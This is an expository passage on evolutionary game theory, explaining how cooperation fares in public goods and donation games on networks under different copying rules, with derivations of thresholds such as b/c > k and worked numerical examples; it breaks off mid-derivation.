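# Cooperation in public goods games on networks when players copy successful neighbours

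## The game, the network and the copying rule

A public goods game models a group whose members can each contribute to something that all of them will use, whether they contributed or not. Economists have run it in the laboratory for decades, and their stock example is street lighting. *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations* (Perc, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues, 2013) starts from a colony of microbes in which some cells spend energy to release a useful chemical that spreads to every cell. In both cases, those who don't contribute keep their money or energy and still benefit. Contributing should therefore disappear, and theorists have done a great deal of work on when it persists.

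Cooperation may persist partly because people and cells mostly deal with a few neighbours, so a contributor with other contributors around it may do well enough for its behaviour to spread. Evolutionary game theory, which John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in the 1970s, makes this idea testable. In it, strategies that earn more become more common without any strategic reasoning by the players. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, give this process a genetic interpretation, in which successful types leave more offspring, and a cultural one, in which people copy others who are doing better. "Copying" can refer to either.

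### Payoffs in one group

Take a group of G players. A cooperator pays c into a pool and a defector pays nothing. The game multiplies the pool by a number r, the synergy factor, and splits the result equally among all G members, defectors included. If n members cooperate:

- a defector's payoff is rcn/G;
- a cooperator's payoff is rcn/G − c.

With five players, c = 1 and r = 3, each contribution adds 0.6 to everybody's share.

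| Cooperators in the group | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator's payoff | – | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Defector's payoff | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.4 | – |

Five cooperators earn 2 each and five defectors earn nothing, so the group does best when everyone contributes. But if the other four contribute, a player earns 2.0 by contributing and 2.4 by holding back. If none of the others contribute, the two figures are −0.4 and 0. The loss is 0.4 either way, because a contributor gets back only 0.6 of the unit it put in. In general, contributing lowers a player's own payoff by c(1 − r/G) when r is below G and raises the group's total by (r − 1)c when r is above 1, so the game is a dilemma when r is between 1 and G. When r is above G, contributing raises the player's own payoff, and Wang and Su, in *Public goods games on any population structure*, note that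 the game may then no longer be a dilemma.

The table also contains a second comparison, which is easy to confuse with the first. A player who reasons would compare their payoff with what they would have earned by acting differently, and the better choice changes at r = G. A player who copies compares their payoff with someone else's, and in any one group a defector earns exactly c more than a cooperator, whatever the value of r.

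### Groups on a network

N players occupy the nodes of a network. A player's degree, k, is its number of neighbours, and in a regular graph every player has the same degree. In the usual setup, each player organises one game for itself and its neighbours, a group of size G = k + 1, and also joins the games its neighbours organise. Each player therefore takes part in k + 1 games, and a cooperator contributes c to each.

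On a square lattice, each player has four neighbours and so takes part in five games of five players. It shares games with those neighbours and with eight players two steps away. Suppose a single cooperator sits among defectors, again with r = 3 and c = 1. The cooperator loses 0.4 in each of its five games, or 2 in total. Its four neighbours and the four players diagonally across from it each belong to two of those games and collect 1.2 in total. The four players two steps away in a straight line each belong to one and collect 0.6.

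Authors differ on how to combine a player's payoffs from its several games. Perc and colleagues add them, and Wang and Su mainly average them. On a regular graph the sum is G times the average, so the choice only changes the unit of payoff. On a network with uneven degrees the choice matters, because well-connected players play more games.

### Fitness and the four copying rules

A fitness function turns a player's payoff π into a positive number F that serves as its weight in copying. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, use F = 1 − δ + δπ, and Wang and Su use F = exp(δπ), where δ is the selection strength. The two forms differ noticeably when payoffs have a large effect on copying. At δ = 0, payoffs have no effect and copying is random, which is called neutral drift. Weak selection means that δ is close to zero. Some researchers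 write w instead of δ, and physicists use the inverse, the noise K = 1/δ.

The copying rule settles who gets to compare fitness with whom. Four rules cover most of the literature.

| Rule | What happens in one step | Who competes |
|---|---|---|
| Death-birth | A random player's place falls vacant, and a neighbour's strategy fills it with probability in proportion to fitness | The neighbours of the vacancy, with one another |
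| Imitation | A random player keeps its strategy or takes a neighbour's, with probability in proportion to fitness | The same neighbours and the player itself |
| Pairwise comparison | A random player looks at one random neighbour and copies it with a probability that rises with the payoff difference | Two adjacent players |
| Birth-death | One player wins the chance to reproduce, with probability in proportion to fitness, and its strategy replaces a random neighbour's | The whole population, for the chance to reproduce |

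Under the standard pairwise comparison rule, a player copies a neighbour with probability 1/(1 + exp(−δ × (neighbour's payoff − own payoff))). This probability is one half when their payoffs are equal. A player may still copy a neighbour with a lower payoff, but this becomes less likely as δ grows.

A small example shows how the first three rules differ. Let a defector with payoff 1 have four neighbours: two cooperators with payoff 2 and two defectors with payoff 0. With exponential fitness and δ = 0.1, the weights are about 1.22 for each cooperator, 1 for each neighbouring defector and 1.11 for the player itself. When the player updates, it becomes a cooperator with probability 0.55 under death-birth, 0.44 under imitation and 0.26 under pairwise comparison. Under neutral drift, the probabilities would be 0.50, 0.40 and 0.25. The rules therefore differ mostly in how often players change strategy,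 and payoffs have only a small effect. Under birth-death, the probability also depends on the rest of the network, because each neighbour must compete with all other players to reproduce.

The small effect of payoffs on copying depends on where the competing players are. Under pairwise comparison, a defector competes with an adjacent cooperator whose contributions it has just shared. Under death-birth, the neighbours of an empty site compete to fill it, so on a square lattice the competitors are two steps apart, and the previous occupant's payoff has no effect. Under birth-death, the whole population competes to reproduce, but a replacement changes the population only where a cooperator and a defector are adjacent. Ohtsuki and colleagues conclude that under this rule, in their two-player game, only the payoffs of players at that boundary matter, and that cooperators there are always at a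 disadvantage.

They also remark that death-birth, imitation and birth-death give almost the same dynamics in a population without structure but very different ones on a graph. The names can mislead because the effect of the network also depends on which step involves fitness. In the death-birth rule above, the individual who dies is chosen at random and the replacement is chosen according to fitness. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (2019) proves that, for two-player games under weak selection, the network has no effect on the condition for cooperation if death depends on fitness and the replacement is random. The network also has no effect on this condition under the birth-death rule in the table.

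The rules also differ in what they assume about the players. *Asymmetric Evolutionary Games* (McAvoy and Hauert, 2015) classifies death-birth and birth-death as genetic, and imitation and pairwise comparison as cultural. *Imitation dynamics on networks with incomplete information* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) interprets death-birth as cultural too, with a player dropping its old strategy and then considering all its neighbours when choosing whom to copy. In this interpretation, the rules differ mainly in how much information players have. Death-birth and imitation assume that a player can see every neighbour, while pairwise comparison assumes that it sees one.

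### When everyone meets everyone

The baseline is a "well-mixed" population, which has no structure. Two models with different thresholds go by that name.

The first is a network in which every player is linked to every other. Each player's group is the entire population, so all N games are the same game and any cooperator earns exactly c less than any defector. Raising r increases both payoffs equally, which leaves the gap unchanged. Every rule that lets strategies with higher payoffs spread therefore works against cooperators, even when r exceeds N and contributors would get back more than they put in. Wang and Su stress that this follows from copying, because a rational player would contribute at such an r, but a player who looks at others sees only defectors doing better.

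In the second model the population is very large and groups form at random. Cooperators and defectors then meet the same mix of partners on average, so the partners' contributions cancel out of the comparison. What remains is the cooperator's own payment and the part of it that comes back, a difference of rc/G − c. If x is the fraction of cooperators, the replicator equation, the standard description of copying in a large population, becomes

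dx/dt = −c(1 − r/G) · x(1 − x).

With r = 3, G = 5 and c = 1, the coefficient is −0.4. A population that starts with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors has about 2% cooperators after ten units of time, and the fraction keeps falling towards zero. The coefficient is positive only when r is greater than G.

In a finite population, a cooperator cannot be its own partner, so it meets slightly fewer cooperators than a defector does. This raises the threshold from G to G(N − 1)/(N − G), or about 5.2 for groups of five among 100 players. As the group grows to include the whole population, the threshold goes to infinity, which recovers the first model.

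Both models assume that the players one earns from and the players one copies are fair samples of the population. This assumption fails on a network, because copying among neighbours places players with the same strategy next to each other. Hauert (2005), in *Public goods games*, an online tutorial with simulations, describes how cooperators form clusters and so limit how much defectors can take from them. But when r is small, cooperators vanish on a lattice just as they do in a well-mixed population.

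### Two meanings of survival

Papers on networks say that cooperation "survives" or "succeeds" in two different senses, and confusing them makes results seem contradictory when they are not.

The first sense comes from mathematical biology. The population starts with one cooperator, placed at random among N − 1 defectors, and players then copy one another. None of the rules above can bring back a strategy that has died out, so a finite population eventually consists of all cooperators or all defectors. The probability that everyone ends up cooperating is the cooperator's fixation probability, and selection "favours" cooperation if this probability is greater than 1/N.

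The number 1/N is what chance alone would give. If δ = 0 and each player starts with its own colour, copying continues until only one colour is left. The N players' chances of having started with that colour add up to 1, so the average chance is 1/N. On an uneven network the individual chances differ. Maciejewski (2013), in *Reproductive Value in Graph-structured Populations*, proved that each equals the relative reproductive value of the starting position, a measure of how much that position contributes to later generations. Under pairwise comparison, this value is proportional to degree. On a star with one hub and nine leaves, a neutral newcomer takes over with probability 1/2 if it starts at the hub and 1/18 if it starts at a given leaf, but the average over the ten positions is still 1/10. This is why the definition places the first cooperator at random.

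How far below 1/N can selection push a cooperator? For well-mixed populations Traulsen and Hauert derive an exact formula from the odds, at each step, of losing a cooperator rather than gaining one. Under pairwise comparison, where everyone plays in one group and payoffs are averages, those odds are always exp(δc), and the fixation probability comes to

(exp(δc) − 1) / (exp(δcN) − 1).

For N = 100 and c = 1, the neutral value is 1%. At δ = 0.01 the formula gives about 0.58%, and at δ = 0.1 about five in a million. The synergy factor does not appear in the formula.

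The criterion is relative and sets a low bar. Among 100 players, a cooperator that takes over in 1.1% of runs passes, even though cooperators die out in the other 98.9%. Detecting such a small shift takes many simulations. Ohtsuki and colleagues ran a million for each setting, and Wang and Su ran between a million and a billion.

Physicists, by contrast, usually say that cooperators survive if a lasting mixture of both strategies remains. Defectors disappear at a higher value of r. Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2009), in *Topology independent impact of noise on cooperation in spatial public goods games*, started lattices of 400 to 1,600 players a side with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors, let the players copy for up to 100,000 rounds and measured the fraction of cooperators. No mixture in a finite population lasts for ever. But Traulsen and Hauert report that, where the two strategies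 tend to coexist, the average time to fixation grows exponentially with population size and the strength of selection, so a simulation of a large lattice will not reach fixation.

Which sense is useful depends largely on the selection strength, δ. *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity* (Wang, Li and Szolnoki, 2026) shows the same two-player game on a 100 by 100 lattice at two values of δ. At δ = 0.01 one strategy soon takes over, much as under neutral drift, while at δ = 0.1 the lattice settles into a fluctuating mixture of strategies.

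The two tests can also give opposite results for the same game. On the square lattice with summed payoffs, c = 1 and no noise, a player copies a neighbour only if that neighbour earns more. A lone cooperator earns r − 5 and each of its neighbours earns 2r/5. For any r below 5, the cooperator earns less than its neighbours, so none of them copies it and its fixation probability is zero. Yet Szolnoki and colleagues found that, starting from an equal mix of cooperators and defectors, cooperators persist on this lattice at some values of r below 5, and that the r they need is smallest in the noiseless limit.

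## Helping neighbours on a regular graph: the 2006 result

In 2006 Ohtsuki and colleagues found that, for cooperation to succeed on a network, the benefit of helping divided by its cost must exceed the number of neighbours. They derived this threshold for the two-player donation game, and researchers adapted their method to derive many of the later thresholds for public goods games.

In the donation game, a cooperator pays c to give the other player b, and a defector does neither. A two-player public goods game has the same form. When a player contributes 1 to a pool that is multiplied by r and split equally, the other player gains r/2 and the contributor loses 1 − r/2, so b = r/2 and c = 1 − r/2. On a network, each player plays with all k neighbours and either cooperates with all of them or defects against all of them. A cooperator with i cooperating neighbours earns bi − ck, and a defector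 with j cooperating neighbours earns bj.

Ohtsuki and colleagues ask when weak selection favours a single cooperator under the death-birth rule. They assume weak selection because the game is only one of many things that affect an individual's success.

### A ring of players

The simplest regular graph is a cycle, on which everyone has two neighbours. The problem can be solved exactly there because the copies of one cooperator always form an unbroken row, which can grow or shrink only at its ends.

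When the defector just beyond the end of a long row of cooperators dies, two players compete for the empty place. The cooperator at the end of the row has one cooperating neighbour and earns b − 2c, while the defector on the far side has none and earns 0. If the end cooperator dies instead, the competitors are the cooperator behind it, which earns 2b − 2c, and the defector in front, which earns b. In both cases the cooperator earns b − 2c more than the defector, so the row tends to grow when b/c is greater than 2.

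On most other graphs the cooperators break up into scattered fragments, and the number of possible arrangements becomes too large for a direct calculation.

### Two numbers in place of a network

Pair approximation replaces the full arrangement of strategies with two numbers: p, the share of cooperators in the population, and q(C|C), the chance that a given neighbour of a cooperator also cooperates. Other quantities can be calculated from these, such as q(C|D), the chance that a defector's neighbour cooperates. Counting the links between cooperators and defectors from either end gives the same total, so p(1 − q(C|C)) = (1 − p)q(C|D). The method is approximate because it assumes that a player's own strategy is enough to predict its neighbours' strategies, and that players two steps away add no information. Ohtsuki and colleagues formulated it for an infinite tree, which has no loops.

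Under weak selection, p changes much more slowly than q(C|C). When payoffs don't matter (δ = 0), p has no tendency to rise or fall, so for small δ its average change is proportional to δ. But q(C|C) changes even at δ = 0, because copying alone puts players with the same strategy next to each other.

It settles where the gains and losses of cooperator–cooperator links balance. When a cooperator's strategy fills a defector's place, the neighbour that supplied it certainly cooperates, and each of the other k − 1 neighbours cooperates with probability q(C|D). The change creates 1 + (k − 1)q(C|D) new links between cooperators on average. When a defector's strategy fills a cooperator's place, the supplier is a defector, so the change destroys (k − 1)q(C|C) such links. Under neutral drift these two events are equally common, and the balance is

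(k − 1) × [q(C|C) − q(C|D)] = 1.

So if we leave out one neighbour of each player, a cooperator has on average exactly one more cooperating neighbour than a defector has, whatever the fraction p of cooperators. On a graph where each player has k neighbours, a cooperator's neighbour cooperates with probability q(C|C) = p + (1 − p)/(k − 1). With four neighbours and 30% cooperators, this probability is 0.53, and a defector's neighbour cooperates with probability 0.20. Among three neighbours, a cooperator has 1.6 cooperators on average and a defector has 0.6.

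### Where b/c > k comes from

Consider a cooperator and a defector competing for an empty site next to both of them. The previous occupant either helped both or helped neither, so what they received from it cancels. That leaves k − 1 other neighbours who may have helped. The cooperator has paid for helping all k of its neighbours, the lost one included. On average:

- the cooperator's payoff is b(k − 1)q(C|C) − ck;
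- the defector's payoff is b(k − 1)q(C|D).

In the 2006 model, a cooperator gives up c for each of its k neighbours, and each neighbour gains b. When an individual dies, its neighbours compete to fill the empty site. A cooperator competing for the site has, on average, one more cooperating neighbour than a defector competing for it, so their payoffs differ by b − ck. With k = 4, b = 5, c = 1 and 30% cooperators, the cooperator's average payoff is 4 and the defector's is 3, leaving out what both received from the individual that died. In a large population under weak selection, selection therefore favours cooperation when b/c > k.

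Because p has dropped out, selection pushes in the same direction whether cooperators are rare or about to take over. If each link of the network has its own two-player pool, the condition becomes r > 2k/(k + 1). With four neighbours, r must exceed 1.6, compared with 2 in a large well-mixed population.

Each additional neighbour raises the cost of cooperating, but the advantage from clustering stays fixed at one extra helper. Ohtsuki and colleagues conclude that cooperation does best where people have few connections. They add that the effective k could be small in a real social network, where someone may have many acquaintances but few close ties.

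### From a payoff lead to a fixation probability

To turn the lead in payoff into a fixation probability, Ohtsuki and colleagues treat p as diffusing at random with a slight drift, a method from population genetics. They assume that q(C|C) always has the balanced value found above, so p is the only variable left.

For the donation game, with one replacement per unit of time, their general formulas reduce to:

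- average change in p: δ × (k − 2)/((k − 1)N) × p(1 − p)(b − ck);
- variance of the change: (2/N²) × (k − 2)/(k − 1) × p(1 − p).

Let φ(p) be the probability that cooperators eventually take over when their present share is p. Its expected value cannot change from one moment to the next, which gives the equation

0 = m(p)φ′(p) + ½v(p)φ″(p),

where m is the average change and v the variance. Only the ratio of m to v matters for the solution. In that ratio the factors involving p cancel, and what remains is δN(b − ck)/2. For small δ the solution is approximately

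φ(p) = p + (δN/2)(b − ck)p(1 − p),

and a single cooperator, with p = 1/N, takes over with probability

1/N + δ(b − ck)(N − 1)/(2N).

For N = 100, k = 4, c = 1 and δ = 0.001, a benefit of 6 raises a single cooperator's probability of taking over the population from 1% to about 1.10%, and a benefit of 3 lowers it to about 0.95%. A single defector among cooperators has a probability of taking over below 1/N exactly when a single cooperator's is above 1/N. The method fails at k = 2, where both the average change and the variance are zero, so the 2006 paper uses the exact calculation for the cycle in that case.

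The criterion covers the full spread of cooperation, from one cooperator to all N individuals. Ohtsuki and colleagues contrast it with an earlier condition, implicit in work by van Baalen and Rand, for a few cooperators to start spreading. In van Baalen and Rand's model, which also has empty sites, b/c must exceed k²/(k − 1), or about 5.3 for four neighbours.

### Why the copying rule changes the answer

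The cooperator's lead of b − ck applies when it and a defector sit on either side of a vacancy. If the two are direct neighbours, the cooperator still has one more cooperator among its other k − 1 neighbours than the defector has among its own, but the defector also has the cooperator itself as a neighbour. Both therefore receive help from the same number of players on average, and the cooperator trails by ck.

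Under birth-death updating, the competition that affects the outcome is always between direct neighbours, so no benefit, however large, can make up the deficit. The same is true of pairwise comparison. In *The Replicator Equation on Graphs*, Ohtsuki and Nowak (2006) found that it behaves exactly like birth-death under weak selection in this approximation.

The imitation rule mixes the two kinds of contest, and one can count them. When a defector updates, a cooperating neighbour competes with the other neighbours that defect, (k − 1)q(D|D) of them on average, and also with the updating defector itself. When a cooperator updates, a defecting neighbour competes with (k − 1)q(C|C) cooperating neighbours and with the updating cooperator. The two averages add up to k. Taking both kinds of update together, cooperators have k contests across the updating player's site, with a lead of b − ck in each,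 and two contests with a direct neighbour, trailing by ck in each:

k(b − ck) − 2ck = k[b − (k + 2)c].

This is positive when b/c > k + 2. Ohtsuki and colleagues also make the result easier to remember by treating imitation as death-birth updating on a network in which every player is linked to itself. Each player then has k + 2 connections, counting both ends of that link.

The birth-death result has proved very robust. In finite populations the benefit actually harms the helper instead of just cancelling out. Taylor, Day and Wild, in *Evolution of cooperation in a finite homogeneous graph*, showed that on networks with a strong kind of symmetry, cooperation is favoured only if −b − c(N − 1) > 0, which is impossible when b and c are positive. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* extends this result to every network in which the weights of each player's links add up to the same total.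 That paper's explanation is that helping a neighbour makes the neighbour more likely to reproduce and replace the helper. Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016), in *Fixation probabilities for any configuration of two strategies on regular graphs*, proved that birth-death updating never favours cooperation on a regular graph, however many cooperators there are at the start and wherever they are placed.

The 2006 rule, b/c > k, is hard to apply to people mainly because it holds only if they ignore their own success when choosing which neighbour's strategy to copy. The payoffs of the game do not determine whether people choose this way.

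### The simulations

Ohtsuki and colleagues tested the death-birth rule on five types of network with 100 and 500 players and average degrees from 2 to 10. They set δ = 0.01 and built a new network after every thousand runs, so that one odd network could not distort the result.

| Network | How they built it |
|---|---|
| Cycle | Each player links to the k/2 nearest players on either side |
| Lattice | Triangular, hexagonal or square grid, the square one with 4 or 8 neighbours |
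| Random regular graph | Random links, with exactly k for every player |
| Random graph | Random links, with k per player on average |
| Scale-free network | New players prefer to link to players who already have many links |

With a million runs per setting, the chance error in the estimate is about 0.01 percentage points for 100 players and about 0.004 points for 500 players, where the neutral probability is 0.2%.

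The fixation probability always crossed 1/N at a b/c slightly above k. The paper therefore describes b/c > k as necessary but not sufficient for a population of a given size. The gap shrank when N rose from 100 to 500. It was widest on random graphs and scale-free networks with an average degree of 10. Scale-free networks fitted slightly worse than random graphs, presumably because their degrees vary more. The k + 2 rule for imitation also agreed well with simulations with 100 players.

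The agreement on cycles with many neighbours and on triangular lattices is surprising at first, because the derivation assumes there are no short loops and these networks are full of them. The authors therefore expected some discrepancy.

### Exact thresholds for finite populations

Within a year Taylor and colleagues had an exact condition for death-birth, on networks that look the same from any pair of players, even after the two have swapped places. They measured how each act of help changes the expected number of offspring of everyone in the population, weighted each change by how closely related that individual is to the helper, and added up. For players who help all their neighbours, the total is positive when

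b/c > (N − 2)/(N/k − 2),

which is the same as k(N − 2)/(N − 2k).

This threshold approaches k as N grows, but can be well above k in a small population. For two linked rings of 18 players each, where everyone has three neighbours, the threshold is 3.4. For two linked rings of five, it is 6. Taylor and colleagues simulated networks of 6 to 20 players with three neighbours each, 10,000 times per setting. The formula predicted well where cooperation would start to succeed, even though the game's effects were only moderately small.

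Chen (2013) proved the result for all regular graphs in *Sharp benefit-to-cost rules for the evolution of cooperation on regular graphs*. Chen treats the game as a small disturbance of neutral copying. When n cooperators start in random positions, their fixation probability is n/N, plus δ times a correction, plus terms of order δ². The correction adds up the small advantage or disadvantage that payoffs would give cooperators at each moment of a neutral history.

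Evaluating it requires knowing how often players a few steps apart share a strategy. Chen finds this by tracing the copying backwards. A player's strategy came from a neighbour, whose strategy came from one of its own neighbours, and so on, so the trail is a random walk through the network. Two players' strategies have a common source once their trails meet. On a regular graph, the average meeting times used in the calculation depend only on N and k.

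The resulting threshold for death-birth is the one above, for every connected regular graph and any number of randomly placed cooperators. For imitation, Chen's condition can be rearranged as

b/c > [(k + 2)(N − 1) − k]/(N − 2k − 2).

With 100 players and four neighbours the two thresholds are 98/23, or 4.26, and 590/90, or 6.56. For the sizes that Ohtsuki and colleagues simulated, the formulas give:

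| Neighbours (k) | Death-birth, N = 100 | Death-birth, N = 500 | Imitation, N = 100 | Imitation, N = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.04 | 2.01 | 4.19 | 4.04 |
| 4 | 4.26 | 4.05 | 6.56 | 6.10 |
| 6 | 6.68 | 6.12 | 9.14 | 8.20 |
| 8 | 9.33 | 8.23 | 11.98 | 10.34 |
| 10 | 12.25 | 10.38 | 15.10 | 12.51 |

This accounts for most of what the simulations showed on regular graphs. The crossing point lies above k, and the gap grows with k and shrinks as the population grows. In the donation game, loops do not affect the threshold, so a triangular lattice and a random regular graph with the same N and k have the same threshold. In the public goods game, as Wang and colleagues point out, the exact threshold does depend on the clustering coefficient, and pair approximation misses this.

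For the earlier example, with N = 100, k = 4, b = 6, c = 1 and δ = 0.001, the exact formula gives the cooperator a fixation probability of 1.08%, a little less than the 1.10% from the diffusion method.

Chen's result makes the 2006 rule precise. For any b and c with b/c above k, there is a population size beyond which selection favours cooperation on every k-regular graph, and for any ratio below k there is a size beyond which selection opposes it on all of them. This size can be large when b/c is close to k. With four neighbours each and b/c = 4.1, selection favours cooperation only if there are at least 249 players. When N is 2k or less, no benefit is large enough for selection to favour cooperation. This is the case, for example, in a group of 20 players with ten neighbours each.

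The threshold is the same for one random cooperator as for fifty, so adding cooperators at random does not make the condition easier to meet, but placing them deliberately can. Chen and colleagues derived a threshold for any given arrangement and found that a second cooperator next to the first always lowers it. On a 10 by 10 square lattice whose edges wrap around, their formula gives 4.23 for two adjacent cooperators, compared with 4.26 for one. Arrangement can matter much more on very small networks. On one of their examples, no single cooperator can ever be favoured, but a certain group can be once b/c exceeds 42. On another, every single cooperator has a threshold of 28, but one particular group can never be favoured. As the network grows, the threshold approaches k for every starting arrangement.

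Exact results for networks with uneven degrees came later and need different formulas, so the 2006 finding that the rule works with the average degree on random and scale-free networks still rests on simulations.

### Is it Hamilton's rule?

Ohtsuki and colleagues end by noting a "beautiful similarity" between their rule, b/c > k, and Hamilton's rule from evolutionary biology. Under Hamilton's rule, selection can favour helping a relative if b/c > 1/R, where R is the relatedness between the two individuals (biologists write it as r). If the two rules are analogous, 1/k is a measure of social relatedness, and people with fewer friends have closer ties to them.

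Biologists who work with Hamilton's theory objected to the comparison, though not to the thresholds. In *An inclusive fitness analysis of altruism on a cyclical network*, Grafen calculated that neighbours on a cycle of N players have a relatedness of (N − 5)/(N + 1). For 100 players that is 0.94, whereas the comparison would suggest one half.

The factor of 2 in the rule for the cycle has another source. Suppose a player helps its left-hand neighbour. The help matters only when a player next to that neighbour dies, and half the time that player is the helper. The neighbour then competes for the helper's place with the player on the helper's other side, who has received the same help, so the help gives neither an advantage. Half of the benefit is therefore wasted, and the condition becomes b/2 > c. Under birth-death the whole benefit is wasted, because the neighbour gains equally at the expense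 of the helper and the player on the neighbour's far side, and the average relatedness of these two to the helper is the same as the neighbour's own.

In *The evolution of helping and harming on graphs*, Lehmann, Keller and Sumpter derive both the k and the k + 2 rules, with their corrections for finite populations, from Hamilton's theory. They agree with Grafen that b and c in the donation game are not the benefits and costs in Hamilton's rule, which have to include the extra competition that help creates for the helper's own offspring. They also point out an easily overlooked assumption, that only one individual dies at a time. Earlier kin selection models with nearly the same life cycle replaced the whole population at once, and Lehmann and colleagues call this difference crucial for the survival of costly help.

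The two camps agree on every number but disagree about the explanation, and there the critics have the better case. The analogy covers death-birth but doesn't explain why cooperation fails under birth-death, where players are also related to their neighbours. An account based on who competes with whom covers both. Taylor and colleagues explain it by distance: under birth-death, the extra competition caused by help falls on the recipient's neighbours, including the helper, while under death-birth it falls on players one step further away.

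### The replicator equation on graphs

The fixation probability gives the chance of a final outcome and leaves out the course of events. For very large networks, Ohtsuki and Nowak used the same pair approximation to describe how the share of cooperators, x, changes over time. They found that a regular graph leaves the form of the replicator equation unchanged and only alters the payoffs. For the donation game, if one leaves out positive constants that affect only the speed:

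- under death-birth, dx/dt is proportional to x(1 − x)(b − kc);
- under imitation, to x(1 − x)(b − (k + 2)c);
- under birth-death and pairwise comparison, to x(1 − x)(−c).

The thresholds are the same as before, and in this game one strategy always drives out the other. Other games behave differently, and here the equation is more informative than a threshold. The alteration to the payoffs is a single number that the graph adds to what a cooperator earns against a defector and subtracts from what a defector earns against a cooperator. Under death-birth this number is

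[(k + 1)(R − P) + S − T]/[(k + 1)(k − 2)],

where R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, S for cooperating with a defector and T for defecting against a cooperator.

Ohtsuki and Nowak's example has R = 5, S = 0, T = 8 and P = 1 on a graph where everyone has three neighbours. The correction is 2, which raises S to 2 and lowers T to 6. With the original payoffs, defectors always do better. With the corrected ones, each type does better when it is rare, so the population settles at half cooperators and half defectors. If the payoffs are instead R = 15, S = 0, T = 16 and P = 8, cooperators take over if they start above five sevenths of the population and vanish if they start below it. As the number of neighbours k grows, the correction shrinks towards zero and the graph behaves like a well-mixed population.

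Ohtsuki and Nowak conjectured that the equation would also apply to many networks with uneven degrees if k were replaced by the average degree, but they could not prove it. Chen (2020), in *The replicator equation in stochastic spatial evolutionary games*, proved part of this for death-birth updating by showing that the shares of the strategies follow an equation of this form on a wide range of large networks, including irregular ones and ones that don't look like trees. But the constants in Chen's equation depend on how random walks meet on the particular network, and Chen notes that the role of the average degree is still unclear.

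The proof also shows that "weak selection" covers two situations. The exact thresholds come from fixing N and letting δ go to zero, so that chance mostly determines the outcome and selection only slightly changes the probabilities. The replicator equation applies when δ is small but much larger than 1/N, in which case a large population follows a nearly predictable path. Selection favours cooperation in both situations if b/c > k, but only in the second will a sizeable minority of cooperators in a large population then almost certainly take over.

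## The public goods game on a regular graph under weak selection

In the donation game, a cooperator's help goes only to its neighbours, and none of it comes back. In the public goods game, a contribution also reaches players two steps away, who belong to the neighbours' groups, and the contributor recovers part of it. Wang and Su work out how these differences change the threshold. On a large regular graph, the critical synergy factor r* equals the group size G under pairwise comparison and birth-death. Under death-birth it is

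G² / [(G − 2)C + G + 2],

where C is the clustering coefficient, the share of pairs of a player's neighbours who are also neighbours of each other. Qi Su and three colleagues published both thresholds in 2019, and Wang and Su recover them from a method that also covers uneven networks.

A large square lattice has groups of five and no triangles, so r* is 5 under pairwise comparison and 25/7 (about 3.57) under death-birth updating. The derivation assumes that the network looks the same from every player's position, as a lattice does when its edges wrap around.

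### Where a contribution goes

Let x be 1 for a cooperator and 0 for a defector. Player i takes part in G games, its own and those of its k neighbours, and its average payoff over them is

(rc/G²) × [xᵢ + 2 × (sum of x over i's neighbours) + (sum of x over the neighbours' neighbours)] − cxᵢ.

The 2 is there because adjacent players meet in two games, one organised by each. The last sum counts a player once for every two-link path from player i to them, so it counts player i k times, once for each path to a neighbour and back.

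On a square lattice, this divides a cooperator's contributions into 25 equal shares. The cooperator gets 5 of them back, the eight players who are in two games with it get 2 each, and the four who are in one game with it get 1 each.

Random walks, which Chen used to trace copying backwards, also give a shorter way to write the payoff. Let s(n) be the chance that a walk of n steps from a cooperator ends at a cooperator. Wang and Szolnoki (2023), in *Inertia in spatial public goods games under weak selection*, use this notation to express the expected payoff of a player n steps away from the cooperator:

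π(n) = (rc/G²) × [s(n) + 2k·s(n + 1) + k²·s(n + 2)] − c·s(n).

The weights 1, 2k and k² add up to G², the number of shares.

### The walk sums

As in the donation game, weak selection favours cooperation if a cooperator earns more than the players it competes with, averaged over a neutral history. Under pairwise comparison, it competes with its neighbours, so the condition is π(0) > π(1). Under death-birth updating, it competes with the other neighbours of a vacant site, which are two steps away, so the condition is π(0) > π(2). Some two-step walks return to the cooperator, but comparing it with itself doesn't affect the condition.

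The last quantity needed, s(n), follows from the average meeting times in Chen's proof, known as coalescence times. Players whose copying histories meet sooner are more likely to share a strategy, and s(n) decreases linearly with τ(n), the average coalescence time between the two ends of a walk of n steps. The slope is unknown, but it appears in every term of the condition and cancels. Wang and Su define τ(n) as a sum over all pairs of players, which on a regular graph is Nk times this average, and the factor Nk also cancels.

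The values of τ(n) follow from one another. Take two players at the ends of a walk of n steps and trace their histories backwards. After one unit of time, one of the two histories has moved to a random neighbour, so the pair is now at the ends of a walk of n + 1 steps. This would give τ(n) = 1 + τ(n + 1), except that some walks end where they began. In those cases the two histories have already met and the time is zero. Let p(n) be the chance that a walk of n steps returns to its start, and let M be the average time two histories need to meet again after parting from the same player. Then

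τ(n + 1) = τ(n) + M·p(n) − 1.

A very long walk can end anywhere, so p(n) averages 1/N while τ(n) stops growing. This is possible only if M = N.

Let p(n) be the probability that a random walk is at its starting vertex after n steps. Then p(0) = 1, and p(1) = 0 because the first step always leaves the starting vertex. After two steps, the walk is back with probability p(2) = 1/k. It can return in exactly three steps only by going round a triangle, which has probability p(3) = (k − 1)C/k².

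| Steps n | Return chance p(n) | τ(n) | Square lattice, N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | N − 1 | 99 |
| 2 | 1/k | N − 2 | 98 |
| 3 | (k − 1)C/k² | N(1 + 1/k) − 3 | 122 |
| 4 | not needed | N(1 + 1/k + p(3)) − 4 | 121 |

The value for two steps is lower than for one because a quarter of the two-step walks on this lattice return to their starting node, where the coalescence time is zero.

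### Pairwise comparison and birth-death

Putting τ(n) into the condition π(0) > π(1) gives

(r/G²) × {[τ(1) − τ(0)] + 2k[τ(2) − τ(1)] + k²[τ(3) − τ(2)]} > τ(1) − τ(0).

The left side is the advantage that cooperators get from the pools and the right side is the cost of contributing. For the square lattice with 100 players, the braces contain 99 − 8 + 384 = 475, so r must exceed 25 × 99/475, or 5.21. In general the expression in braces simplifies to G(N − G), and

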